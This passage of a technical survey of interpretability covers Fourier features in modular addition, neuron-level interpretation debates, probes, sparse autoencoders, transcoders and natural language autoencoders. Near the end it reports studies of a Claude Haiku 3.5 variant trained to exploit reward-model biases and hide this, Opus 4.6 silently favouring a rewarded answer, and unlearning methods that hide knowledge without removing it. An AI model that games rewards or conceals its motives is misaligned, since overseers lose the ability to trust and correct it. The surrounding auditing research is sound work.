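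With the phases aligned, this becomes Σₖ ûₖv̂ₖŵₖ, where ûₖ is the amplitude of frequency k in u, and likewise for v and w. If the squared amplitudes of each function add up to 1, the sum is largest when all three of the neuron's functions use the same single frequency, which gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If each function splits its strength equally between the same two frequencies, the sum is only 2 × (1/√2)³ ≈ 0.71.

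The network as a whole benefits from using all the frequencies. With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. If they contribute equally, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, so no wrong answer scores higher than the others.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks with one hidden layer did learn all the frequencies. However, the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used only three to eight, and changing the training settings could even produce a different mechanism. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a sparse set of frequencies in recurrent networks too. The margin argument therefore predicts the type of feature better than the number of features.

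### Modular addition without a network

Mallinar and colleagues showed that an RFM can also learn modular arithmetic, and *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) reproduced the result. When the RFM is trained on a random half of the 3,721 pairs for p = 61, its test accuracy reaches 100% after a delay like the one in networks.

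In the first round, M is the identity, so the kernel depends only on whether two pairs share a number in the same position. The AGOP updates then give M a block-circulant structure, in which each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are Fourier waves, which connects M to the features in networks. The kernel fits the training pairs perfectly in every round, so only the change in M can explain the later success on new pairs. Grokking therefore doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent.

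The exact matrix seems to matter less than its structure. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that RFMs based on FACT and on the ansatz learned different matrices from the same training pairs, and that random circulant matrices also appear to be good enough.

Tomàs and colleagues found that the choice of training pairs can matter far more than their number. They trained an RFM on every pair except those of the form (a, a), again with p = 61. Test accuracy on the 61 missing pairs was 0%. When they moved one random pair from the training set to the test set, accuracy rose to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. With a quadratic kernel, accuracy rose more slowly, to 62% after they had moved 100 pairs and 91% after 200.

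The original training set is symmetric, so whenever it contains (a, b), it also contains (b, a). The RFM learned only this symmetry, so it could give (b, a) the same label as (a, b) but could not predict any other labels. This doesn't help with (5, 5), which stays the same when its entries are swapped. Removing one random pair breaks the symmetry, but removing (a, b) and (b, a) together preserves it, and accuracy stayed near zero in that case.

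As a further test, the team started the RFM with a matrix that encoded only the swap and trained it on a random half of the pairs. It correctly classified exactly those test pairs whose mirror images were in the training set. The symmetry account therefore predicts which test pairs the RFM will classify correctly, which is much more specific than a correlation between matrices. The experiments covered only kernels, and Tomàs and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently on the same data.

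RFMs and networks differ more clearly when the data are corrupted. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) gave some training pairs wrong labels. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFM's fell quickly. With 32% of the labels wrong, the gap was 68 percentage points. RFMs also did worse when some pairs appeared more often than others.

To find the cause, Pasternak took the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% wrong labels and used them in ordinary kernel regression. The result was almost perfect at every noise level, so kernel regression could handle the noise once it had good features. The problem was in the AGOP step, probably because the RFM's predictor had fitted the wrong labels, which distorted its gradients. A modified RFM, which transforms the labels first and averages the AGOP over several rounds, closed 64% of the gap on average. The noise experiments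 suggest that an RFM and a network use different mechanisms, even though they can learn very similar features on clean data.

### Evidence from language models

Most tests of these theories use tables, small images or synthetic functions, though Boix-Adsera and colleagues cite evidence that the ansatz also holds in transformers. The theories are far from predicting which features a large language model will learn from its training text.

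RFMs are already useful for working with language models. Pasternak cites work that uses them to steer the concepts in a model's output, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues cite work that uses them for monitoring. In such work, an RFM learns from the activations of a trained model, so its success doesn't show that the model's own training followed the ansatz.

FACT applies in principle to most weight matrices in a transformer, and developers often use weight decay in pretraining. But FACT is exact only at convergence, and developers generally stop pretraining while the loss is still falling. The poor match during most of the CIFAR-10 training suggests that FACT could be quite inaccurate for such models.

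Neural LoFi doesn't cover attention, which Dandi and colleagues leave for future work. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found cosine patterns in the attention weights of a transformer trained on modular addition. However, it describes a full account of how transformers and large language models perform the task as still out of reach, especially in theory.

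## Reading features from individual neurons

Without a theory that predicts a large language model's features, researchers have to look for them in the trained network. Individual neurons are the obvious place to start, because finding them doesn't require training a second model. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) suggest that each neuron might be a meaningful variable for later layers to use, since the neurons of one layer are the inputs to the next.

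Much of the field gave up on interpreting individual neurons in the early 2020s. In late 2026, researchers at the AI startup Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that this was a mistake.

### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

The full procedure has five steps, though many studies skip some of them:

1. **Collect top examples.** Run the network on a large dataset and keep the inputs that give the neuron its highest activations.
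2. **Synthesise an input.** For an image network, start from random pixels, hold the weights fixed, and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the activation. This is feature visualisation. Text consists of whole tokens, which can't change gradually, so for a language model the analyst searches for strongly activating passages or has another model write them.
3. **Match labelled concepts.** Take photographs in which people have marked every pixel belonging to, say, a car. Count the pixels that are both marked and strongly activating, and divide by the number that are either. If the neuron is active over 100 pixels, the car covers 80 and the two areas share 60, the score is 60/120 = 0.5.
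4. **Write a description.** A person or a language model looks at the evidence and proposes a phrase such as "names of ships".
5. **Score the description on held-out inputs.** A second person or model, who sees only the description, predicts the activation on each token of new text. A common score is the correlation with the real activations. For real values of 0, 5, 0 and 8 and predictions of 0, 6, 3 and 7, it is 0.91.

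Researchers now use language models for much of this work, because there are too many neurons for people to describe by hand. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

A single description is enough only if the neuron has a single meaning. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows for several. Its system breaks a neuron's activations into simple components, groups these into distinct meanings, and refines each description by checking it against the neuron. The resulting descriptions correlated better with the real activations than descriptions written in one pass.

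All five steps concern what activates a neuron, so a description could get a perfect score even if the neuron had no effect on any output.

### Three objections

Early studies found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. But other neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

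Neurons in language models seemed even harder to read. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, cites two results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*.

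Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, trace the move away from neurons to three observations:

- **Neurons with several meanings.** A single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Automated descriptions fit poorly, and they can change when the analyst takes the top examples from a different dataset.
- **Representations that seem to change between layers.** If every layer uses its own coordinates, an analyst can't easily relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 20.
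- **Facts spread over many neurons.** If no single neuron holds a fact, there is no obvious place to read or edit it.

The leading explanation for neuron polysemanticity was superposition, and researchers turned to dictionary methods to undo it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes, including perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons.

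### A second look at InceptionV1

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped establish that example, now thinks he misread it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

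Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores and reads a feature this way. Requiring later neurons to read the feature is stricter than the definition Shi and colleagues use, under which the network itself need not read it.

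His main evidence comes from retraining. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no easily interpretable neurons. He blames this on architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools that made the result look worse. He retrained the model with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He judges that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret.

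He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated things whenever they run short of neurons, because the smallest versions would then have been the most confusing.

Holding size and data fixed makes this a good test of the architecture. But a layer with readable neurons may contain other features. SoLU is an activation function designed to make neurons easier to read. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes the researchers' suspicion that it created two tiers of features, one aligned with neurons and another that appeared only when the first was absent. Examining neurons individually would miss the second tier.

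Other studies of image networks favour combinations of neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic neurons in the model's early layers into parts with clearer meanings. This fits superposition, but an autoencoder that splits one broad concept into several narrow ones would give the same result. In AlexNet, an older classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could attribute that to AlexNet's age, though nobody seems to have tested this.

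He thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

This kind of explanation is risky because a person can find some link between almost any two things. Watching a neuron develop during training is a partial safeguard, because it shows whether the intermediate stages appear. If the V-shape reading is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car, which the superposition reading doesn't predict.

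Cammarata calls his thesis a working hypothesis, but some critics think even that overstates it. MIT Technology Review reported responses from three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since it is possible to label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together.

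### Gated neurons in language models

In a transformer, these neurons sit in the part of each layer called the MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. In many recent models they are gated. If x is the MLP's input, a gated neuron has the activation

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here g and u are two sets of learned weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g·x works as a gate for u·x. If u·x = −3, the activation is about −11.8 when g·x = 4, but only about 0.2 when g·x = −4.

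A neuron with activation a adds aw to the residual stream, where w is a vector fixed by training. A strongly positive activation adds a large multiple of w and a strongly negative one adds a large multiple of −w, so each neuron has two poles, which can have different meanings.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He stresses that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The tools matter too, since some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool that judged them looked only at the preceding text.

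Tigges and colleagues published more systematic tests in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For the second test in the table, they traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into modes.

| Test | What it concerns | Result |
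|---|---|---|
| Set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero | Effect | Loss rises by 2.9% |
| Group activations into modes | Causes and effect | Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest |
| Use the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | Activation | 95% accuracy |
| Remove the neuron, then put back activations predicted from its description | Activation, scored by effect | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage |
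| Write text to activate the neuron | Activation | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first result allows the analyst to concentrate on strong activations, though it doesn't show that those are readable. A 2.9% rise in loss is small. With a typical loss of 2 nats per token, it lowers the probability of the right token by about 6% on (geometric) average. The average could still hide serious damage to a rare ability.

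The 95% figure depends on random text being an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge finds 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also flags 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Overly broad descriptions can also pass the test. "American states" would separate text about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would.

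The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the predicted activations have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. But it covers only strong activations. Neurons have most of their influence in about the top and bottom 3% of activation values, and Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions were also most precise there. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado also responds, though rarely, to tornadoes.

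The analysis of modes also includes random directions as baselines. If strong activations along random directions fell into as few modes as those of individual neurons, the result would reflect the layer as a whole rather than anything special about its neurons.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts as inneratom-ai responded to the sparsity result by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed to keep more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

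The group also questions the original figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they kept all of a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together would have lowered it to 12% for the same loss.

This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, because a neuron can have only one function and still be one of the 286,000 that a prediction needs. A person couldn't realistically read all of those neurons, and using an AI agent to do it would be expensive. A single behaviour may need far fewer, and inneratom-ai credits the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits of neurons can be small and faithful to the model. The group plans to test the 90% figure in a separate study.

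testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where people need them most. The post asks for tests on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on system prompts and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

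### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons by their outputs. Their clearest example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds the token "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Because these topics are unrelated, anyone looking only at what activates the neuron would call it polysemantic. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so "John" corresponds to −w.

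To see what a vector contributes, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A lens, in the loose definition of mischief's guide *The logit lens zoo* (2026), turns activations into something people can read, usually a list of tokens. Elie's *J-space, open models* explains the J-lens as follows. Nudge the residual stream at some layer, record how the final layer moves in response, and average over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J for that layer. Multiplying by the unembedding U, the matrix that turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token, gives the lens reading of a neuron's output vector:

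scores = UJw.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with (1, 0) raising the score of "blue" at the final layer and (0, 1) raising the score of "John". A neuron with w = (1, 0) would promote "blue" if the later layers left its output unchanged. If those layers typically move the first coordinate into the second, then J = [0 0; 1 0] and Jw = (0, 1), so the neuron promotes "John" instead.

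Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Some of this consistency is built in, because a neuron can only add a multiple of w, whatever its inputs. w itself could still have mixed unrelated concepts, but apparently it seldom does.

The J-lens's limits affect this number. It represents concepts as tokens, so it could miss a contribution that no token expresses. It also averages over contexts, so if later layers use a vector one way in half of them and the opposite way in the rest, the effects cancel and the lens shows nothing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and mostly discards the clusters that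 give poor readings.

Shone and Dunlap tested the other two objections by intervening on the models. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes sense because every layer adds to the same residual stream. The objection about facts was half right. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst can still read how the model recalls it.

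These answers only partly resolve the first objection. Even if a neuron's output always means "John", a mixture of inputs still activates it, so it remains hard to know when it will fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested both the inputs and outputs of neurons by using them for two practical tasks. The first was detecting harmful text, which depends on what activates a neuron. The second was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations and depends on the neuron's output vector.

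The neurons were selected using top examples, automated descriptions and lens readings, without training on labelled data. As detectors, they generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This difference between detection and steering is consistent with neurons having cleaner outputs than inputs, though the classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

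An auditor also used neurons to find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In another case study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and comparing neurons before and after this training helped show how.

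## Extracting features with probes and sparse dictionaries

A network's architecture fixes its neurons, but its feature directions have to be found because they can point anywhere in activation space. Methods for finding them differ mainly in what the analyst has to supply. A probe needs labelled examples of a property that someone has already named, while a sparse autoencoder needs only activations.

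### Probes and differences of means

To test whether a layer represents "written in French", an analyst collects the layer's activations on French and other texts, then fits a probe to predict from them whether a text is French. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, and predicts French if the result is positive. Its accuracy on new texts shows how well a linear map can read the property from that layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to look for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length.

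The difference of means is simpler still. Average the activations for the French texts, average the rest, and subtract. The result is a direction, but usually not the one that a probe finds. Take two independent features stored as

h = f₁(1, 0) + f₂(0.6, 0.8).

The difference of means for f₁ is (1, 0), which is its feature direction. A probe for f₁ must not respond to f₂, so its weights are (1, −0.75), which have an inner product of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8). These weights read f₁ correctly but are wrong for changing it, because adding them to an activation would raise f₁ by 1.56 and also lower f₂ by 0.94.

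Correlations between features distort the difference of means. If f₂ is present in 80% of the texts with f₁ and 20% of the texts without it, the difference of means tilts to (1.36, 0.48), and steering with it would also add some f₂. This method also misses any property that changes the spread of activations but not their average.

An analyst who knows all the properties that matter for a task can build a whole dictionary from averages of activations. Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. Earlier work had identified the relevant properties. They rebuilt each activation as the overall average plus one offset per property, and the model still did the task. Sparse autoencoders trained on activations from the same task came close to this dictionary in tests of behaviour. Autoencoders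 trained on general text did worse on every test, though they were also tuned less.

Probes restricted to a few neurons can also test whether a property is concentrated in those neurons. In the Pythia language models, such probes revealed single neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

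### Control tasks

Suppose a layer stores only which word is at each position. A large enough probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "run" a verb, and so predict parts of speech well even though the network does not represent them.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe memorises labels instead of reading information from the network. The analyst gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe must have memorised them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A large probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points. A linear probe that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its accuracy is much better evidence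 about the network, even though it is slightly lower.

Control tasks don't rule out that the property was already easy to read before training, so the probe also needs an untrained network as a baseline. Probes for castling rights scored 0.89 on a chess model with random weights, because castling rights depend heavily on how far the game has gone and on how the moves are written. Even passing both checks doesn't show that the network uses the property.

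### Building a sparse autoencoder

Nobody can write down labels for features that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for a large set of directions such that a few of them at a time can rebuild each activation. These directions are its dictionary. To build one:

1. **Collect activations.** Run the network on a lot of text and store the activation h at one layer for each token.
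2. **Encode.** Compute Uh + b, where U has one row per latent. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in h.
3. **Apply a sparsity rule.** The original choice is a ReLU, which gives the latent values z = ReLU(Uh + b).
4. **Decode.** Rebuild the activation as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a vector of length 1, the latent's direction.
5. **Train.** Adjust U, b, D and c by gradient descent to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

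The sum Σ zᵢ is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild activations using hundreds of latents at once, and nothing would push it towards readable ones. The columns of D need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the latent values tiny and the columns long.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents' values. If a latent's true value is 3 and λ = 1, the loss is (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 2.5 because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error.

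### Why the penalty favours combinations

A more serious problem is that the cheapest dictionary may not contain the network's own features. Suppose the network stores "red" along (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1), so a red triangle has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), has two exact ways to rebuild it:

- "Red" and "triangle" with value 1 each, at an L1 cost of 2.
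- The third latent alone with value 1.41, at an L1 cost of 1.41.

The penalty therefore favours a latent for "red triangle". A ReLU encoder can easily make the switch, for example with these three latents:

z₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), z₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), z₃ = ReLU(1.41h₁ + 1.41h₂ − 1.41).

For (1, 0) only z₁ is active, for (0, 1) only z₂, and for (1, 1) only z₃. The dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, so the reconstruction error does not reveal that z₁ now means "red and not a triangle" instead of "red". An analyst who used z₁ to detect red things would miss every red triangle. Researchers call it absorption when a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases.

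Penalising the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values still favours combination latents, because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. Not every combination latent is necessarily an artefact. The network may well treat "red triangle" as a single unit, but the autoencoder would produce the latent even if it didn't.

### Sparsity rules and dictionary sizes

Later designs changed the sparsity rule. Suppose the encoder computes 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 for four latents:

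| Rule | Values after the rule | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | The penalty strength λ |
| TopK with k = 1 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | The number k of latents kept for each activation |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | A penalty on the number of active latents; training sets each latent's threshold |

TopK sets the number of active latents directly, but it uses the same number for simple and complicated activations. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU leaves values above its threshold unchanged rather than shrinking them. Gated SAEs also avoid most of the shrinkage, by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. At many sites, they needed about half as many active latents as the older design for the same reconstruction quality, but people in a blinded comparison found the two designs'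 latents about equally easy to interpret.

Matryoshka SAEs aim to stop a latent for a combination of features from replacing the latents for its parts. They order the latents and train the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If "red" and "triangle" are in the first group, they have to be active for a red triangle, because that group must reconstruct the activation without any later latent. On Gemma-2-2B, this cut a measure of absorption for words' first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. On board-game models, whose true features researchers know in advance, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

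End-to-end SAEs are trained to minimise the change in the network's output when the rebuilt activation replaces the original, rather than the error in the activation itself. This is because activations can vary a lot along a direction that hardly affects the output. In one case, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents around such a direction, while an end-to-end version had two.

The analyst also has to choose the number of latents and how many may be active at once, and neither has a known correct value. If too few can be active, latents tend to mix correlated features, and if too many can, they form other meaningless mixtures. In large dictionaries many latents die, meaning they stop being active on any input. The share of dead latents reached 90% in some large TopK runs. Researchers at OpenAI then trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed, which kept the share to 7% in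 a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on anything but small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs used ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty.

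| Latents | Share dead | Latents still live (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

The latents were often surprisingly abstract. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, division by zero and invalid inputs to functions, but not on the same typo in English prose. When the team set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. This is good evidence about that latent, but the team had chosen it because it was interesting.

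They also checked whether the latents merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. In a random sample of 100 latents and 100 neurons, automated descriptions predicted the latents' activity significantly better than the neurons'. But that comparison concerns what activates a neuron, and Shone and Dunlap's later results suggest that neurons may be cleaner in their outputs.

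Larger dictionaries had more specific latents. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. Even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Whether a concept got its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary may still represent a concept without a dedicated latent, because several broader latents together can identify it.

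Many of the twelve million live latents probably overlap, so their number is not a count of features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with mostly random directions also do surprisingly well on some of the usual tests.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activation at one point in the network but not how the next layer transforms it. If one SAE sits before an MLP and another after it, the effect of a latent in the first on a latent in the second runs through all the MLP's neurons and changes with the input.

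A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. It receives the MLP's input h and learns to produce the MLP's output, using a few active latents. It can then stand in for the MLP. If latent i in one transcoder has value zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later transcoder has encoder weights uⱼ, then latent i contributes

zᵢ(dᵢ·uⱼ)

to the input of latent j along the direct path through the residual stream. With dᵢ = (1, 0) and uⱼ = (0.5, 2), the product dᵢ·uⱼ is 0.5, so a value of 4 contributes 2. The factor of 0.5 depends only on the weights and is the same for every input, which makes it possible to list a latent's connections without running the model. Such connections are the basis of attribution graphs, which trace a single output back through many latents.

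The formula leaves out indirect paths and treats attention as fixed. It also describes the transcoder's computation, which might differ from how the MLP produces the same outputs. Evidence on transcoders' accuracy conflicts. The paper that introduced them for language models reported that they matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project found them strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning may explain the conflicting results.

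A direction written to the residual stream tends to stay there, so separate dictionaries for each layer may learn it repeatedly. Crosscoders avoid this repetition by letting a latent read from and write to several layers. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

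### Decomposing the weights

The weights can also be split up directly. The basic piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads the input along one direction and writes the result along another. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in many different ways. For instance, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of one piece that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece that copies the part of the input along (1, 1) and one that copies the part along (1, −1).

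We can use the data to choose between the splits. If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the coordinate split needs only one piece per input, while the diagonal split needs both. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for simple pieces that add up to the trained weights, most of which are unnecessary on any given input.

The largest test Shi and colleagues describe used a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. The method, VPD, split 28 million of these parameters into 38,912 rank-one pieces. It requires that removing any combination of the pieces marked unimportant for an input leave the output unchanged. Between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stayed in use whether the researchers allowed half as many pieces in total or four times as many. With transcoders, by contrast, the number of live latents grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count suggests that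 VPD is finding something about the network rather than just using however many pieces it is allowed.

But the method didn't fully meet its own condition. After 320 steps of searching for the worst case, the team found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. The method also hasn't been tested on models anywhere near the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

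### Describing activations in words

After training a sparse dictionary, researchers still have to work out what its latents mean, and there can be millions of them. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are meant to avoid this step by describing an activation in text and then rebuilding the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes up to about 500 tokens of text. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from this text alone.

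Untrained copies write nonsense, so the verbaliser and reconstructor both need a warm start. Another Claude model reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

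This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. On five tasks with known answers, the descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. The Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they are mainly useful for comparing NLAs with one another.

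Interventions are more convincing. In one experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers would be rewarded, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team edited the description of one activation so that even numbers were penalised, changing only "reward" to "penalty" and naming no particular answer. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often.

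The hardest test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models (models that score responses during training) and to hide this. An AI agent with access to an NLA could discover the behaviour without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA had started from a copy of the model it was auditing, so its weights already held some of the hidden knowledge. This is fine for auditing, but some of what the NLA revealed may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

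### How the descriptions go wrong

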